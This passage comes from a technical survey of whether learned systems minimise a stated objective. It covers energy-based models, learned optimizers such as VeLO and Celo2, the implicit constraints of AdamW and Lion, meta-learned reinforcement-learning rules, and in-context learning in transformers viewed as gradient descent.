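The guarantee is narrower with the usual normalization layers. It requires η to be a positive constant times a diagonal matrix of the layer's trained scales, and it covers each token (a word or piece of a word) only after the earlier tokens have settled. When training can set η freely, the energy is still in the code but doesn't have to fall. Dehmamy and colleagues note that the versions with the guarantee don't necessarily perform best.

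### Defining the output as the solution to a problem

Heaton and Wu Fung (2022), in *Explainable AI via Learning to Optimize*, begin with the problem and choose the update afterwards. Their model's output for data d is

N(d) = the x in C that minimizes f(x; d)

where people write some parts of the function f and the constraint set C, and training supplies the rest. For reconstructing CT scans, the output is the image with the lowest trained penalty among those that meet two conditions. Every pixel must lie between 0 and 1, and the scanner readings that the image implies must be within a tolerance δ of the actual readings. A standard algorithm runs until successive images stop changing. Longer runs satisfy the constraints more precisely, and a user can trace a property of the output to the line that requires it.

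They also attach certificates to each output. A certificate measures one property of the output, compares the value with values from training data, and returns "pass", "warning" or "fail". For example, suppose two unknown numbers have a measured sum of d = 10, and the property is the relative error |x₁ + x₂ − 10|/10. Suppose also that 20 reference outputs had errors of 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 0.20, and that the user sets "pass" for errors below the 90th percentile and "fail" for errors at or above the 95th.

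| Output | Relative error | Share of reference errors at or below it | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| (7, 4) | 0.10 | 0.50 | pass |
| (7, 4.8) | 0.18 | 0.90 | warning |
| (7, 6) | 0.30 | 1.00 | fail |

A label indicates how unusual an output is, not whether it is right. The first output misses the reading by 10 percent and still passes, because the reference outputs were no better. Both (10, 0) and (5, 5) match the reading exactly, so choosing between them requires another certificate, such as one that counts nonzero entries.

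In the CT experiment, a standard image network called U-Net failed the check against scanner readings on 96.95 percent of test images, while Heaton and Wu Fung's model never failed it. Their model was nearly guaranteed to pass because the check is built into it as a constraint. The certificate for the trained penalty is a better test of the method, and its results are mixed. Their model failed it on 5.70 percent of images and U-Net on 3.20 percent, although U-Net's images were the worst on average, at 27.32 decibels against 31.73 for their model. In a separate trading experiment, the risk certificate flagged every trade proposed by a handwritten method that ignored noise in its data, and none of those trades could go through.

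However, Heaton and Wu Fung train the step that is supposed to lower the penalty rather than the penalty itself, and a trained step may not correspond to any penalty. Their convergence condition requires the step to be a weighted average of the identity and a map that never moves two points further apart. The step (x, y) → ((x + y)/2, (y − x)/2), which averages the identity with a quarter-turn, meets this condition. But its Jacobian is asymmetric, so no penalty corresponds to it. A model could therefore converge reliably even though one of the terms in its stated problem doesn't exist.

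### Networks that are proximal steps by construction

A proximal step for a penalty R takes a point y and returns the x that minimizes

½‖y − x‖² + R(x)

so it balances staying close to the input against lowering the penalty. This is the step that plug-and-play methods replace with a denoiser. Fang, Buchanan and Sulam (2023), in *What's in a Prior?*, build networks that always compute a proximal step for some penalty. They rely on a theorem of Rémi Gribonval and Mila Nikolova, which states that a continuous map f is a proximal step for some R exactly when f is the gradient of a convex function ψ. Fang and colleagues therefore use a network for ψ and keep it convex by restricting certain weights to non-negative values and using smooth activation functions that are convex and never decrease. The gradient of this network is the denoiser.

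The penalty can then be calculated from the trained network. The lowest value of the sum above, viewed as a function of y, has gradient y − f(y). The function ½‖y‖² − ψ(y) has the same gradient, so the two are equal up to a constant. Substituting x = f(y) into the sum and rearranging gives

R(f(y)) = ⟨y, f(y)⟩ − ½‖f(y)‖² − ψ(y)

where ⟨ , ⟩ is the dot product. Take f to be soft-thresholding, which moves every number 1 closer to zero and sends numbers between −1 and 1 to zero. Its ψ is ½ max(|y| − 1, 0)². At y = 3, f(y) = 2 and ψ(y) = 2, so R(2) = 6 − 2 − 2 = 2. At y = −1.5, the same calculation gives R(−0.5) = 0.5. The penalty is |x|. To evaluate R at an image of their choice, users first have to find the y that f maps to it. This is a convex minimization problem once ψ includes a small quadratic term.

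This makes it possible to compare two images by their penalties, which the Recurrent Inference Machine's implicit prior doesn't allow. On handwritten digits, the recovered penalty rose as Fang and colleagues added noise. It also rose and then fell along a blend from one digit to another, so R isn't convex even though ψ is. R's non-convexity may explain why the design works for images. When Belanger and colleagues made the energy itself convex, they couldn't get reasonable denoising results. Fang and colleagues came within 0.2 decibels of the best rival in all four of their deblurring tests, though they used only 20 images. They also proved that the reconstruction algorithm converges. *Towards Distribution-Shift Uncertainty Estimation for Inverse Problems with Generative Priors* (2025) also uses these networks as priors.

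Even when a network's penalty is known exactly, it may not describe the data. Fang and colleagues tested this with numbers drawn from a Laplace distribution, for which the correct penalty is |x|. Training with squared error or absolute error produced valid proximal networks, but their penalties differed from |x|. The recovered penalty came close to |x| only when the network was trained with a loss that rewards nearly exact answers and treats all large errors about the same.

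### Unrolled algorithms

An unrolled algorithm is a fixed number of steps of a known procedure, written as the layers of a network and then trained. Wisdom, Powers and colleagues (2016), in *Interpretable Recurrent Neural Networks Using Sequential Sparse Recovery*, did this for signals that arrive in sequence with too few measurements. The original algorithm minimizes the sum over time of

½‖x(t) − ADh(t)‖² + λ₁‖h(t)‖₁ + (λ₂/2)‖Dh(t) − FDh(t−1)‖²

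The first term penalizes misfit to the measurements x(t), where A describes the measuring device, D is a dictionary of patterns, and h(t) lists how much of each pattern is present. The second term favours using few patterns. The third penalizes departures from F's prediction based on the previous signal.

Each iteration takes a gradient step and then applies soft-thresholding. When an iteration is written as a network layer, the layer's matrices are formulas in quantities such as the dictionary D and the step size. For example, the input matrix is DᵀAᵀ divided by α, where α is the inverse of the step size. After training, anyone can look up the dictionary, the step size and the two penalty weights.

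Wisdom and colleagues trained a three-layer version to reconstruct images column by column. The weight λ₁ rose from 0.5 to 3.07, which they take as a sign that sparsity had become more important, and α rose from 1 to 2.02. But λ₂ fell from 1 to −0.04. A negative λ₂ rewards departures from the prediction. It is also impossible in the statistical model behind the algorithm, where λ₂ is proportional to a variance times a precision, neither of which can be negative. Wisdom and colleagues suggest forbidding negative values in future.

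A reader can find this problem in a single number, which counts in favour of the design, since no weight in an ordinary LSTM has an expected sign. But the network was trained to produce good images after three steps, not to solve the stated problem, so any of the weights could have shifted to compensate for the missing iterations. The larger λ₁ may partly reflect this. Wisdom and colleagues describe their aim as "model interpretability", as opposed to human interpretability.

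### Reading and comparing energies

*Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers* (Gladstone, Nanduru and colleagues, 2025) describes a transformer that assigns a scalar energy to a context paired with a candidate prediction, such as a distribution over next words, and improves the candidate by gradient descent. Because the energy is a single number, users can read it at every step and stop when it settles. They can also start several candidates from different random points and keep the one with the lowest energy. The gain from choosing among candidates grew from 4–8 percent early in training to 10–14 percent later.

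Gladstone and colleagues also compared energies across words. Easy words such as "the" quickly reached low energies, while harder ones such as "fox" had higher energies that didn't settle. They interpret this as the model representing its uncertainty. The training method doesn't guarantee this, because it scores only the predictions that the descent produces, and the descent uses only derivatives with respect to the prediction. Adding any function c(x) of the context to the energy E would leave every step and every training loss unchanged. An energy of 2 in one sentence therefore needn't mean the same as an energy of 2 in another. Comparisons between candidates for the same context are safer, because c(x) cancels out.

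Even then, a lower energy is useful only if it goes with a better answer. *Learning Iterative Reasoning through Energy Minimization* reports that, on tasks such as filling in a matrix, the learned energy correlated well with a candidate's distance from the correct solution. That energy applied directly to candidate answers. Many newer models instead refine a hidden state and then decode it, and a person has no independent way to judge whether one hidden state is better than another.

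*Reasoning as Energy Minimization over Structured Latent Trajectories* (Johansson, 2026) describes a model whose answers got much worse when it minimized its built-in objective. An encoder turns a problem into a vector, gradient descent lowers a learned energy over a series of hidden states, and a decoder reads the answer from the last state. On small 3-SAT problems, decoding the encoder's vector directly scored about 95 percent. Minimizing the energy first reduced the score to about 56 percent, although the energy fell steadily. Johansson describes the score as the share of satisfied clauses. If so, 56 percent is worse than guessing, since random settings satisfy seven-eighths of three-variable clauses on average.

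Johansson's main explanation is that the descent moved the hidden states into regions absent from the decoder's training. Different formulas also ended up near the same low-energy point. The energy was trained to be low for reference trajectories and high for altered ones, with no signal from the decoder, so it could measure resemblance to the reference trajectories without measuring correctness.

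The other two tasks show that checks based on the energy alone can mislead. On shortest-path problems, the energy fell smoothly while every method, including a baseline without an energy, got 0 to 3 percent right. On arithmetic, the energy was almost flat, and its correlation with the error was only 0.073. A rule that stops when the energy no longer changes would stop almost immediately, with a wrong answer. Johansson proposes training the decoder on the states that descent produces and penalizing states that stray far from the encoder's vector, but hasn't yet reported full results for either. The experiments are small, so they show that this failure is possible but not that it is typical.

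### Models that never reach the minimum

Most of these energy models are trained with only a few descent steps, because calculating derivatives through a long descent takes a lot of computation. Belanger and colleagues wrote that with few steps "we lose the contract" that the model is minimizing its energy at all. Their denoisers with 3 steps were better than those with 20, which often made images too smooth. If a model gives its best answers after 3 steps, before the descent has converged, the minimum of its energy may be a worse answer, and someone who studies that minimum will get the wrong idea of what the model produces.

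One remedy is to store the final drafts of earlier training runs in a replay buffer and use some of them as starting points. Training then covers longer descents without the computation needed to differentiate through them. In *Learning Iterative Reasoning through Energy Minimization*, where training used five steps at a time, the buffer reduced the error on shortest paths from 0.0491 to 0.0287. The model, trained on graphs of at most 10 nodes, could also handle graphs of 30 nodes by using extra steps at test time.

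Gladstone and colleagues combined a replay buffer with random noise, random step sizes and a random number of steps. They removed each in turn and measured how much predictions improved with extra computation on sequences of nested brackets, which differed from the training text. They measured this as the percentage improvement in perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text.

| Version | More steps | More steps and choosing the lowest-energy candidate |
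|---|---|---|
| All four techniques | 7.19 | 18.7 |
| Fixed step size | −1.47 | 0.19 |
| Fixed number of steps | 0.00 | 9.65 |
| No noise | 17.2 | 17.0 |
| No replay buffer | 14.8 | 17.8 |

Randomizing the steps clearly helped. The evidence for the replay buffer is weaker, because extra steps alone helped about twice as much without it. The buffer helped only when combined with choosing among candidates, and then only slightly. These results show that training can make a longer descent worthwhile, but they don't prove that the model reaches a minimum.

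Two newer designs address different parts of the problem. *Energy-Based Reasoners* (2026) trains on the intermediate hidden states along the descent as well as the final one. *Classical Energies Learn to Reason 1,000x Faster than Looped Models* (2026) defines its energy over probabilities for each cell of a puzzle, and a person can read those probabilities directly.

Designers can also give each part of an energy its own meaning. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (Dai and Du, 2026) describes learning a separate energy for each requirement and adding them together. For a robot, one energy could score whether a path is physically plausible, another whether it reaches the destination, and a third whether it avoids obstacles. In the ideal case, each energy is 0 where its requirement holds and a large constant elsewhere, so the sum is 0 only where all three hold. If the total is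 high, an engineer can see which requirement raised it.

Dai and Du caution that this depends on the parts' accuracy and relative scales. If the destination term is ten times too large, the lowest-energy path may run through an obstacle. A term's name also describes only what its designers meant it to measure, and training can make it measure something else, as in the red-door mazes.

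## Whether a learned rule minimises the loss it is given

Most learned optimizers have no built-in energy function. A person supplies the loss, and the usual test is whether it falls. But a large network can reach nearly the same loss with many different parameter settings, so a falling loss doesn't show which of them the optimizer will reach, or why.

### Two rules that both reach zero

Take the loss f(x, y) = ½(x + y − 1)², with x and y both starting at 0. Every point on the line x + y = 1 has a loss of zero. The gradient has the same entry for both parameters, r = x + y − 1, so gradient descent always changes x and y equally and ends at (0.5, 0.5). Now suppose that a rule moves x four times as fast:

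x ← x − 4αr,  y ← y − αr

Along this path x is always four times y, so the path ends at (0.8, 0.2). For small α, both rules lower f at every step, and both reach zero. The loss alone would show only a difference in speed.

On the line, x²/4 + y² is lowest at (0.8, 0.2), where it equals 0.2, compared with 0.3125 at (0.5, 0.5). Gradient descent likewise finds the point on the line where x² + y² is lowest. In effect, each rule has brought f to zero and also minimized a second function, which isn't in the program and depends on how fast the rule moves each parameter.

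The second function also depends on the starting point. From (a, b), the faster rule ends where (x − a)²/4 + (y − b)² is lowest, so the function measures distance from that point, giving movement in x less weight. Gradient descent and Adam also have biases of this kind. A learned rule's bias is harder to work out in advance because it depends on trained weights.

### Scoring on training loss or validation loss

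Such a bias could come from the meta-objective. In *Understanding and correcting pathologies in the training of learned optimizers*, Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2019) trained one optimizer design on two meta-objectives. The optimizer was a network of about a thousand weights, and it trained a 20,000-parameter image classifier to sort photographs into ten classes over 10,000 steps. They scored one version of the optimizer on the classifier's average training loss and the other on validation loss, which is the loss on images that the classifier has not trained on.

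Both versions used gradients of the training loss. On new sets of classes, the version scored on training loss brought that loss close to zero faster than tuned handwritten optimizers, but the resulting classifiers did poorly on test images. The version scored on validation loss was also fast, and its classifiers reached a lower test loss than those trained with Adam, even after Adam's learning rate, schedule and regularization were tuned over more than 2,000 settings. The two versions reached different solutions to the same training loss because their weights had been shaped by different scoring criteria, which were no longer part of the program.

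Meta-training may not minimise the meta-objective, so knowing the meta-objective isn't always enough to predict its effect. Metz and colleagues meta-trained a single number, Adam's learning rate, for a small digit classifier, starting from 0.001, which was close to the best value. When they computed derivatives over short stretches of each run, meta-training lowered the rate and made the score worse. The sum of these derivatives tended to have the opposite sign to the true derivative. Longer stretches fixed the problem, but the 2016 optimizer had trained on stretches of only 20 steps.

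### A drift towards zero

A follow-up tested directly for a hidden preference. Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2020), in *Tasks, stability, architecture, and compute*, meta-trained an optimizer on about 6,000 tasks, again scoring it on validation loss. They then ran it on

f(x, y) = ½(x − y)²

where every point with x = y is a perfect solution. From each starting point, Adam went to the nearest point on this diagonal. The learned optimizer also approached the diagonal but drifted along it to (0, 0), as if the loss contained a penalty on large parameters. They call this implicit regularization.

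A handwritten rule can reproduce the drift by taking gradient steps on f with α = 0.1 and also shrinking both parameters by 1 percent at each step. The difference x − y shrinks by 21 percent per step, while the sum x + y shrinks by only 1 percent. Starting from (3, 1), the point is close to (1.64, 1.63) after 20 steps, and the loss is about 0.0002. The point then drifts slowly to the origin, whereas plain gradient descent would have stopped at (2, 2). Almost all of the drift happens after the loss is too small to see on an ordinary plot.

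This bias is stronger than the one in the first example because the endpoint no longer depends on the starting point. The rule could learn it because its inputs include the parameter values. The gradient is zero everywhere on the diagonal, so a rule that received only gradients, like the 2016 LSTM, would make the same updates at (2, 2) and (5, 5) once its internal state no longer held information about the path there.

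The drift makes sense for an optimizer scored on validation loss, since models with smaller weights often do better on new data. But the test can't confirm this explanation, because it compared the learned optimizer with Adam, not with a version meta-trained on training loss. The test involved only two parameters, so it gives little evidence of how strong the effect is in a real network. Metz and colleagues also gave the optimizer the current validation loss as an input, so it had more than one way to favour models that generalize.

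### VeLO and the end of the run

For *VeLO*, the next optimizer in this line of work, Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022) changed the meta-objective to the training loss at the last step of a run. They found that this led to lower final losses than using the average loss.

A meta-objective based only on the final loss doesn't limit how high the loss goes earlier in the run. Suppose the loss is ½(10x² + y²), the start is (1, 1), and a rule takes two gradient steps, one of size 0.1 and one of size 1. If the small step comes first, the loss goes from 5.5 to 0.405 to 0. If the large step comes first, it goes from 5.5 to 405 to 0. That meta-objective scores both orders the same, whereas one based on the average loss strongly favours the first.

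VeLO sometimes raises the loss during part of a run, or leaves it flat. It receives the fraction of the run completed as an input, and in runs of 1,000 to 10,000 steps the loss dropped sharply just before the end, whatever length the user had set. Two runs with the same model and gradients can therefore differ because one user asked for more steps.

Metz and colleagues also compared several ways of continuing training past the planned end on 620 tasks. Simply continuing to run VeLO gave the worst final loss in 52 percent of them, and in the example they plotted, the loss slowly diverged. Restarting VeLO on the trained model often caused a large spike in the loss. The loss also jumped immediately when they switched to VeLO on a model partly trained with another optimizer. Gradient descent with a small enough step would have lowered the loss from any of these points. VeLO lowers the loss over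 a whole run that starts from random parameters and stops on schedule, which is what its meta-objective rewarded, but a single VeLO update need not lower the loss.

The size of the weights also changed in unusual ways. When VeLO trained a language model of 100 million parameters, many runs diverged because the activations grew without limit. Adding a very small weight decay stopped this. Metz and colleagues think the likely cause was that the model was much larger than anything in VeLO's meta-training. On an image classifier, *Celo2* reports that the norm of the weights changed unusually during training with VeLO, unlike with AdamW, and attributes this to VeLO's meta-objective, which counts only the final loss. Both explanations are plausible, but nobody has tested either in isolation. In the second case, the comparison optimizer, Celo2, differs from VeLO in its architecture and the way it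 scales its steps as well as in its meta-objective. A cleaner test would meta-train the VeLO design under two meta-objectives, as the 2019 experiment did with a smaller learned optimizer.

### Leaving the step size to the user

VeLO's meta-training took about 4,000 TPU-months (a TPU is a Google chip for machine learning). Celo2 needed 4.5 GPU-hours. Its team meta-trained it on four image collections shrunk to 8 by 8 pixels and scored it on the average loss over runs of at most 2,000 steps. Much of the saving came from learning less. If u is the update that Celo2's small network proposes for a block of parameters p, the program computes

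p ← p − η ( u / rms(u) + λp )

where rms(u) is the root mean square of the entries of u, η is the user's learning rate and λ is the weight decay. (In the full version, the orthogonalizing step comes first.) The network therefore controls the direction of the update but not its length, and it can't postpone progress until the end of the run by changing the size of its steps. The team reports that an earlier version, which learned the schedule as well, failed on large tasks.

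In the largest test, Celo2 trained a language model of 1.3 billion parameters, about a million times the size of its meta-training tasks. It reached a lower loss than tuned AdamW and VeLO, though the run used half the recommended amount of text per parameter. On ImageNet classification it matched VeLO's final loss in about half the steps, and on Atari games it did about as well as AdamW while VeLO stalled. Celo2 nearly tied with Muon at 124 million parameters, using a scaling factor of 0.2 borrowed from a variant of Muon. Without that factor, its final loss was about 0.01 higher than Muon's.

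Work from July 2026 improved on Celo2 by changing the meta-objective again. In *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization*, the score at each step is

(1 − a) × (difference from an expert's step) + a × (loss on the task)

where the expert is a handwritten optimizer and a rises from 0 to 1 over meta-training. At the beginning, then, the learned optimizer earns its score entirely by copying AdamW or Muon, in both the direction and the length of the step. Any bias of the expert could carry over, although the later stages, which score the task loss, might remove it. The method, called ELO, also restarts many runs from the point where an earlier run reached its lowest loss, so that meta-training spends more time on the late steps where learned optimizers tend to fail.

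One result in the same work suggests that the choice of rule affects the solution in practical networks as well as in two-parameter examples. Engineers usually prevent image models from overfitting by randomly altering the training images, which is called augmentation. At the strength that suited AdamW, the learned optimizers overfitted. They needed stronger augmentation, which made AdamW's results worse. Here the learned rules apparently didn't favour the simpler or smoother solutions that generalize well, though the result doesn't identify what they do favour.

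### Where learned optimizers now win

In October 2026 Choi and colleagues tested their optimizer, which took 0.87 GPU-hours to meta-train, on twelve small tasks. With Adam updating the input and output layers of the language models, it improved on Adam's default settings by 5.3 percent on average. VeLO improved on them by 4.5 percent, and the best tuned handwritten rule, stochastic gradient descent with momentum, by 3.7 percent. Celo2 did 6 percent worse than default Adam. This figure is hard to compare with Celo2's own results because Choi and colleagues ran Celo2 in its recommended configuration, whereas the Celo2 team picked the best of seven learning rates for each task.

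A learned optimizer tied with Adam when training BERT-Base, a language model with 110 million parameters. Both reached a loss of 7.410. The much smaller BERT-Tiny reached about half that loss in the same experiments, so the tie may only mean that neither optimizer trained the larger model well.

| Task | Learned optimizer | Handwritten rival | Better result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, 30 and 124 million parameters | Celo2 with ELO | Muon, AdamW | Learned |
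| Language model, 1.3 billion parameters | Celo2 with ELO | AdamW | Learned |
| Language model, 1.3 billion parameters | Celo2 with ELO | Muon | Handwritten |
| Language model, 8 billion parameters | VeLO | Adafactor, untuned | Handwritten |
| ImageNet classifiers | Optimizers trained with ELO | AdamW | Learned |
| Atari games | Celo2 | AdamW | About equal |
| Nine graph problems, on average | Choi and colleagues | Four tuned rules | Learned |
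| Small vision transformer | Choi and colleagues | AdamW, tuned | Handwritten |

Learned optimizers now often beat AdamW, including on models far larger than those they were trained on. They don't yet have a clear lead over the best handwritten rules on large language models, and 1.3 billion parameters is still small for a language model in 2026. VeLO beat 15 handwritten rules with tuned learning rates on all 83 tasks of its own benchmark, but it fell behind above roughly 500 million parameters or 200,000 steps. Celo2 needs more memory than Adam because it keeps three momentum averages.

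### The hidden constraint in AdamW and Lion

Handwritten rules can have unstated objectives too. An engineer who wants small weights can add a penalty ½λ‖x‖² to the loss and run Adam on the total. AdamW instead uses the gradient of the loss alone and applies weight decay separately. Engineers trained large language models with AdamW for years, but Xie and Li (2024) noted in *Implicit Bias of AdamW* that it wasn't clear whether AdamW was optimizing any particular function.

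To find out, they first looked at a simpler rule, which AdamW comes to resemble when the gradients have no noise and the parameters settle down:

x ← x − η ( sign(∇f(x)) + λx )

The same rule can be written as

x ← (1 − ηλ) x + ηλ c, with c = −sign(∇f(x))/λ

Every coordinate of c is either 1/λ or −1/λ, so c is a corner of the box in which no parameter is larger than 1/λ in absolute value. It is also the point in the box where the straight-line approximation to f is lowest. Each step moves x part of the way towards c. This is the Frank-Wolfe algorithm, a 1956 method for minimizing a function inside a convex set. If x starts inside the box, it stays there, because it only moves towards other points in the box.

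Unlike a penalty, the constraint changes the solution only when the minimum of the loss lies outside the box. Suppose the loss is f(x) = ½(x − 3)², which has its minimum at x = 3. With λ = 0.25, the box extends to 4, and the rule settles at 3 if its steps shrink, just as it would without weight decay. With λ = 1, the box extends only to 1, and the rule stops there. Adding the penalty ½λx² to the loss would instead move the minimum to 2.4 for λ = 0.25 and 1.5 for λ = 1.

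Xie and Li prove that if AdamW converges, its limit is a KKT (Karush-Kuhn-Tucker) point of the problem of minimizing f within the box. At such a point, no small move within the box lowers f to first order, and if f is convex, the point minimizes f over the box. The theorem assumes exact gradients from the whole dataset, learning rates that never increase but have an infinite sum, and a running average of squared gradients that decays no faster than the running average of gradients. Xie and Li give a counterexample in which the last condition fails and AdamW converges to a point that is not a KKT point. Real training uses noisy gradients and stops after a fixed number of steps, so the theorem describes a tendency of AdamW more than the outcome of any actual run.

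Lion, an optimizer found by an automated search through programs, has the same constraint, although the search was not set up to produce one. In *Lion Secretly Solves Constrained Optimization, as Lyapunov Predicts* (2023), Chen, Liu and colleagues showed that Lion minimizes f while keeping every parameter between −1/λ and 1/λ. When they trained an image classifier with λ = 10, all its weights were between −0.1 and 0.1 after about 200 steps. In a two-parameter example, the final loss began to rise only when λ was large enough for the constraint to exclude the minimum.

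Lion can raise f temporarily, so the proof needed another function that always falls. For the continuous-time version of Lion, that function inside the box is

H(x, m) = f(x) + k ( ‖m‖₁ − λ x·m )

Here m is a running average of the negative gradients, ‖m‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of its entries, and k is a nonnegative constant that depends on Lion's settings. Since no entry of λx exceeds 1 in absolute value, the bracket can't be negative, and it is zero when m is zero. The lowest value of H for a given x is therefore f(x).

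This helps with the problem that a process with one Lyapunov function has infinitely many. When the weight decay is zero, Chen and colleagues found a second function, which gives a different weight to the momentum term. But both functions reduce to f when minimised over m, so they rank the parameters identically. The rest points of the process also match the stationary points of the constrained problem. These facts are a good reason to call the constrained loss Lion's objective. Finding it took some effort, even though the team could see the whole rule. They report "working backwards with some guesswork" from inequalities they knew to hold.

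Once people know the constrained objective, they can check it during a run. *Convergence Rate Analysis of LION* (2024) uses the quantity

λ x·∇f(x) + ‖∇f(x)‖₁

which is never negative inside the box and is zero exactly at KKT points. In the one-parameter example with λ = 1, it falls from 3 at x = 0 to 1.25 at x = 0.5 and to 0 at x = 1. The analysis proves that Lion, properly initialized, never leaves the box, and that it approaches a KKT point at the same rate in the number of steps as stochastic gradient descent. The related optimizer Muon has a constraint on whole matrices. According to *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* (2026), Muon with weight decay limits each weight matrix's spectral norm, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector.

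Part of this theory extends to learned optimizers. Xie and Li's proof that the parameters end up within the limit depends only on the size of each update, so it applies to any rule of the form x ← x − η(u + λx) in which the norm of u is at most 1. Celo2's learned updates have this form, because the program divides each one by its root mean square. With λ = 0.1, the root mean square of a block of weights will eventually be at most about 10, whatever the network inside Celo2 computes. But the proof that the rule also finds a low loss within that limit requires u to be the steepest direction, and nothing guarantees that a trained network will output that direction. Someone inspecting Celo2 can therefore derive the constraint from its code, but needs experiments to tell whether it minimizes the loss within that limit.

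### Rules that receive rewards and no loss

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts and receives rewards, but the environment provides no loss to differentiate. Engineers build a loss from quantities with a fixed meaning. The most common is the value v(s), the total reward the agent can expect after situation s, with later rewards counting for less. A standard method moves v(s) towards r + γv(s′), where r is the reward just received, s′ is the next situation and γ is a discount factor. If r is 1, γ is 0.9 and v(s′) is 5, the target is 5.5. Anyone can check a value estimate by letting the agent continue and adding up the discounted rewards.

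In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020) described it as an open question whether an automated process could discover alternatives to concepts as basic as value functions. In *disco rl*, Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) presented a system that did so on a large scale. Their agents choose actions and also output additional predictions, to which the designers assign no meaning. A second network, the meta-network, receives the agent's predictions and rewards and defines the loss that the agent then reduces. At first the meta-network is random, so the agents learn nothing useful from it. Many agents in different environments share one meta-network, and meta-training adjusts it to improve their performance.

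In a learned optimizer such as VeLO, a person writes the loss and a network computes the step. DiscoRL reverses this arrangement. Its agent reduces an explicit loss, and a researcher can print the value, but a low value only means that the agent's outputs are close to the targets the meta-network produces. The stated objective, high reward, is in the meta-objective, which affects the agent's loss through the meta-network's trained weights.

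A rule meta-trained on 57 Atari games transferred to two unseen sets of environments. The team then added those environments to meta-training to produce a second rule, which they tested on further games, including NetHack and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. The rules outperformed or were competitive with the best handwritten ones on several benchmarks. They also worked for agents with many more parameters than those in meta-training.

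Oh and colleagues found that the additional predictions carried information about events a moderate time ahead. Some of it concerned large rewards, which a value function also reflects but mixes with smaller ones. Some concerned the future entropy of the agent's policy, meaning how evenly the agent would later spread its choices over the available actions. An ordinary value function doesn't represent this entropy, but a learning rule could plausibly use it because it indicates where the agent will still be undecided. The researchers identified these quantities only after training, and the predictions may carry other information as well. Because a DiscoRL prediction has no definition to test it against, as a value estimate does, researchers can only compare it with quantities they have thought to measure.

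## Whether an objective can be read out of a trained network

Researchers need a guess about what a network's objective might be before they can look for it. Several teams have proposed an unusually precise one for transformers. They suggest that when a transformer learns in context, from examples in its prompt and with its weights unchanged, it performs gradient descent on a loss defined by those examples within a single forward pass.

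### One attention layer as a gradient step

Suppose the prompt contains pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ) and then a new input x. A linear model predicts y = Φx, where Φ is a matrix. Its least-squares loss on the pairs is

L(Φ) = ½ Σ ‖yⱼ − Φxⱼ‖²

and the gradient is Σ (Φxⱼ − yⱼ)xⱼᵀ. A gradient step of size η from a starting matrix Φ₀ leads to Φ₁ = Φ₀ − η∇L(Φ₀), which predicts

Φ₁x = Φ₀x + η Σ (yⱼ − Φ₀xⱼ)(xⱼ·x)

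The correction is a sum of the old model's errors on the examples, each weighted in proportion to the dot product between that example's input and the new input.

A linear attention layer computes a sum of the same form. It multiplies each token by trained matrices to get a key kⱼ and a value vⱼ, and multiplies the current token by another matrix to get a query q. It then adds Σ vⱼ(kⱼ·q) to the current token. (Standard attention also applies a softmax to the dot products, which turns them into positive weights that sum to 1.) If the matrices produce xⱼ as the key, x as the query and η(yⱼ − Φ₀xⱼ) as the value, the layer adds exactly the correction above.

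The pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) fit y = 2x. At Φ₀ = 0, the gradient is −(2·1 + 4·2) = −10, so one step with η = 0.1 gives Φ₁ = 1 and a prediction of 3 for x = 3. The attention sum is 0.1 × (2·1·3 + 4·2·3), which is also 3. The correct answer is 6, so one step removes half the error.

The layer never computes L or Φ₁. It outputs only the updated model's prediction, and someone inspecting the weights would have to recognise the gradient of a squared error in them.

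### Testing trained transformers

Such weights exist, but training might not find them. To check, von Oswald and colleagues trained transformers to predict the next item in sequences of the form s(t+1) = W\*s(t) plus noise. They drew a new random matrix W\* for every sequence, so a network couldn't store the answer in its weights and had to work it out from the sequence so far. Each pair in the loss consists of neighbouring items, with s(t) as the input and s(t+1) as the target. They also used two harder families of tasks. In one, the network saw only part of the underlying state, and in the other, the state passed through a random nonlinear network as well as W\* at each step.

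The clearest result is for a single layer of linear attention whose tokens already contained both the current and the previous item. After training, the layer's weights had the predicted pattern, and its loss matched that of one gradient step with the best step size and starting matrix. With a fitted step size and starting matrix, the gradient step reproduced the layer's outputs perfectly.

With six layers, the weights were still very regular. The team could replace the 3,200 parameters in each attention head with 16 and lose almost nothing. But the resulting formula was hard to interpret as an optimizer, so they used probes, which are simple linear models trained to read a chosen quantity from a network's activations. The first of the two quantities they looked for was the next item, which should become easier to read from layer to layer if the network is improving its estimate.

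The other quantity was a rescaled version of the input. In the example above, a step size of 0.2 instead of 0.1 would have reached the exact answer in one step, because the squared inputs add up to 5 and 1/5 = 0.2. With several input dimensions, a matrix has to take the place of this number, and von Oswald and colleagues showed how successive attention layers can approximate it. Both quantities became easier to read with depth and sequence length. The network seems to rescale the problem and reduce the error at the same time.

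Complete transformers, with softmax attention and nonlinear layers, behaved similarly. Their first layer learned to copy the previous item into the current token, as the theory requires. The later attention layers could be linear without much loss of accuracy when the inputs had enough dimensions. The prediction errors of three-layer and seven-layer networks fell with sequence length almost exactly as they did for three and seven steps of the theoretical algorithm. The team had tuned that algorithm for performance, not to match the networks.

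The agreement in prediction error is weaker evidence than it looks, because least squares is the statistically correct method for the linear sequences, and any network that predicts them well will make similar errors, whatever method it uses. The single-layer match is stronger evidence, because one gradient step is a poor solution and the network made the same mistakes.

The trained networks made another informative mistake on a task outside their training data. Von Oswald and colleagues gave them ordinary regression examples in the order x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂ and so on. A network that fits every neighbouring pair will also fit a mapping from y₁ to x₂, though the two are unrelated. The networks learned the task from the prompt, but less well than they could have, and their error rose briefly before it fell. A least-squares model fitted to all neighbouring pairs had a similar error curve. The inferred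 objective thus predicted a specific failure on new data, which is close to what one would want from reading an objective out of a network. The researchers caution that their evidence comes from controlled synthetic tasks.

### When training leads to the gradient step

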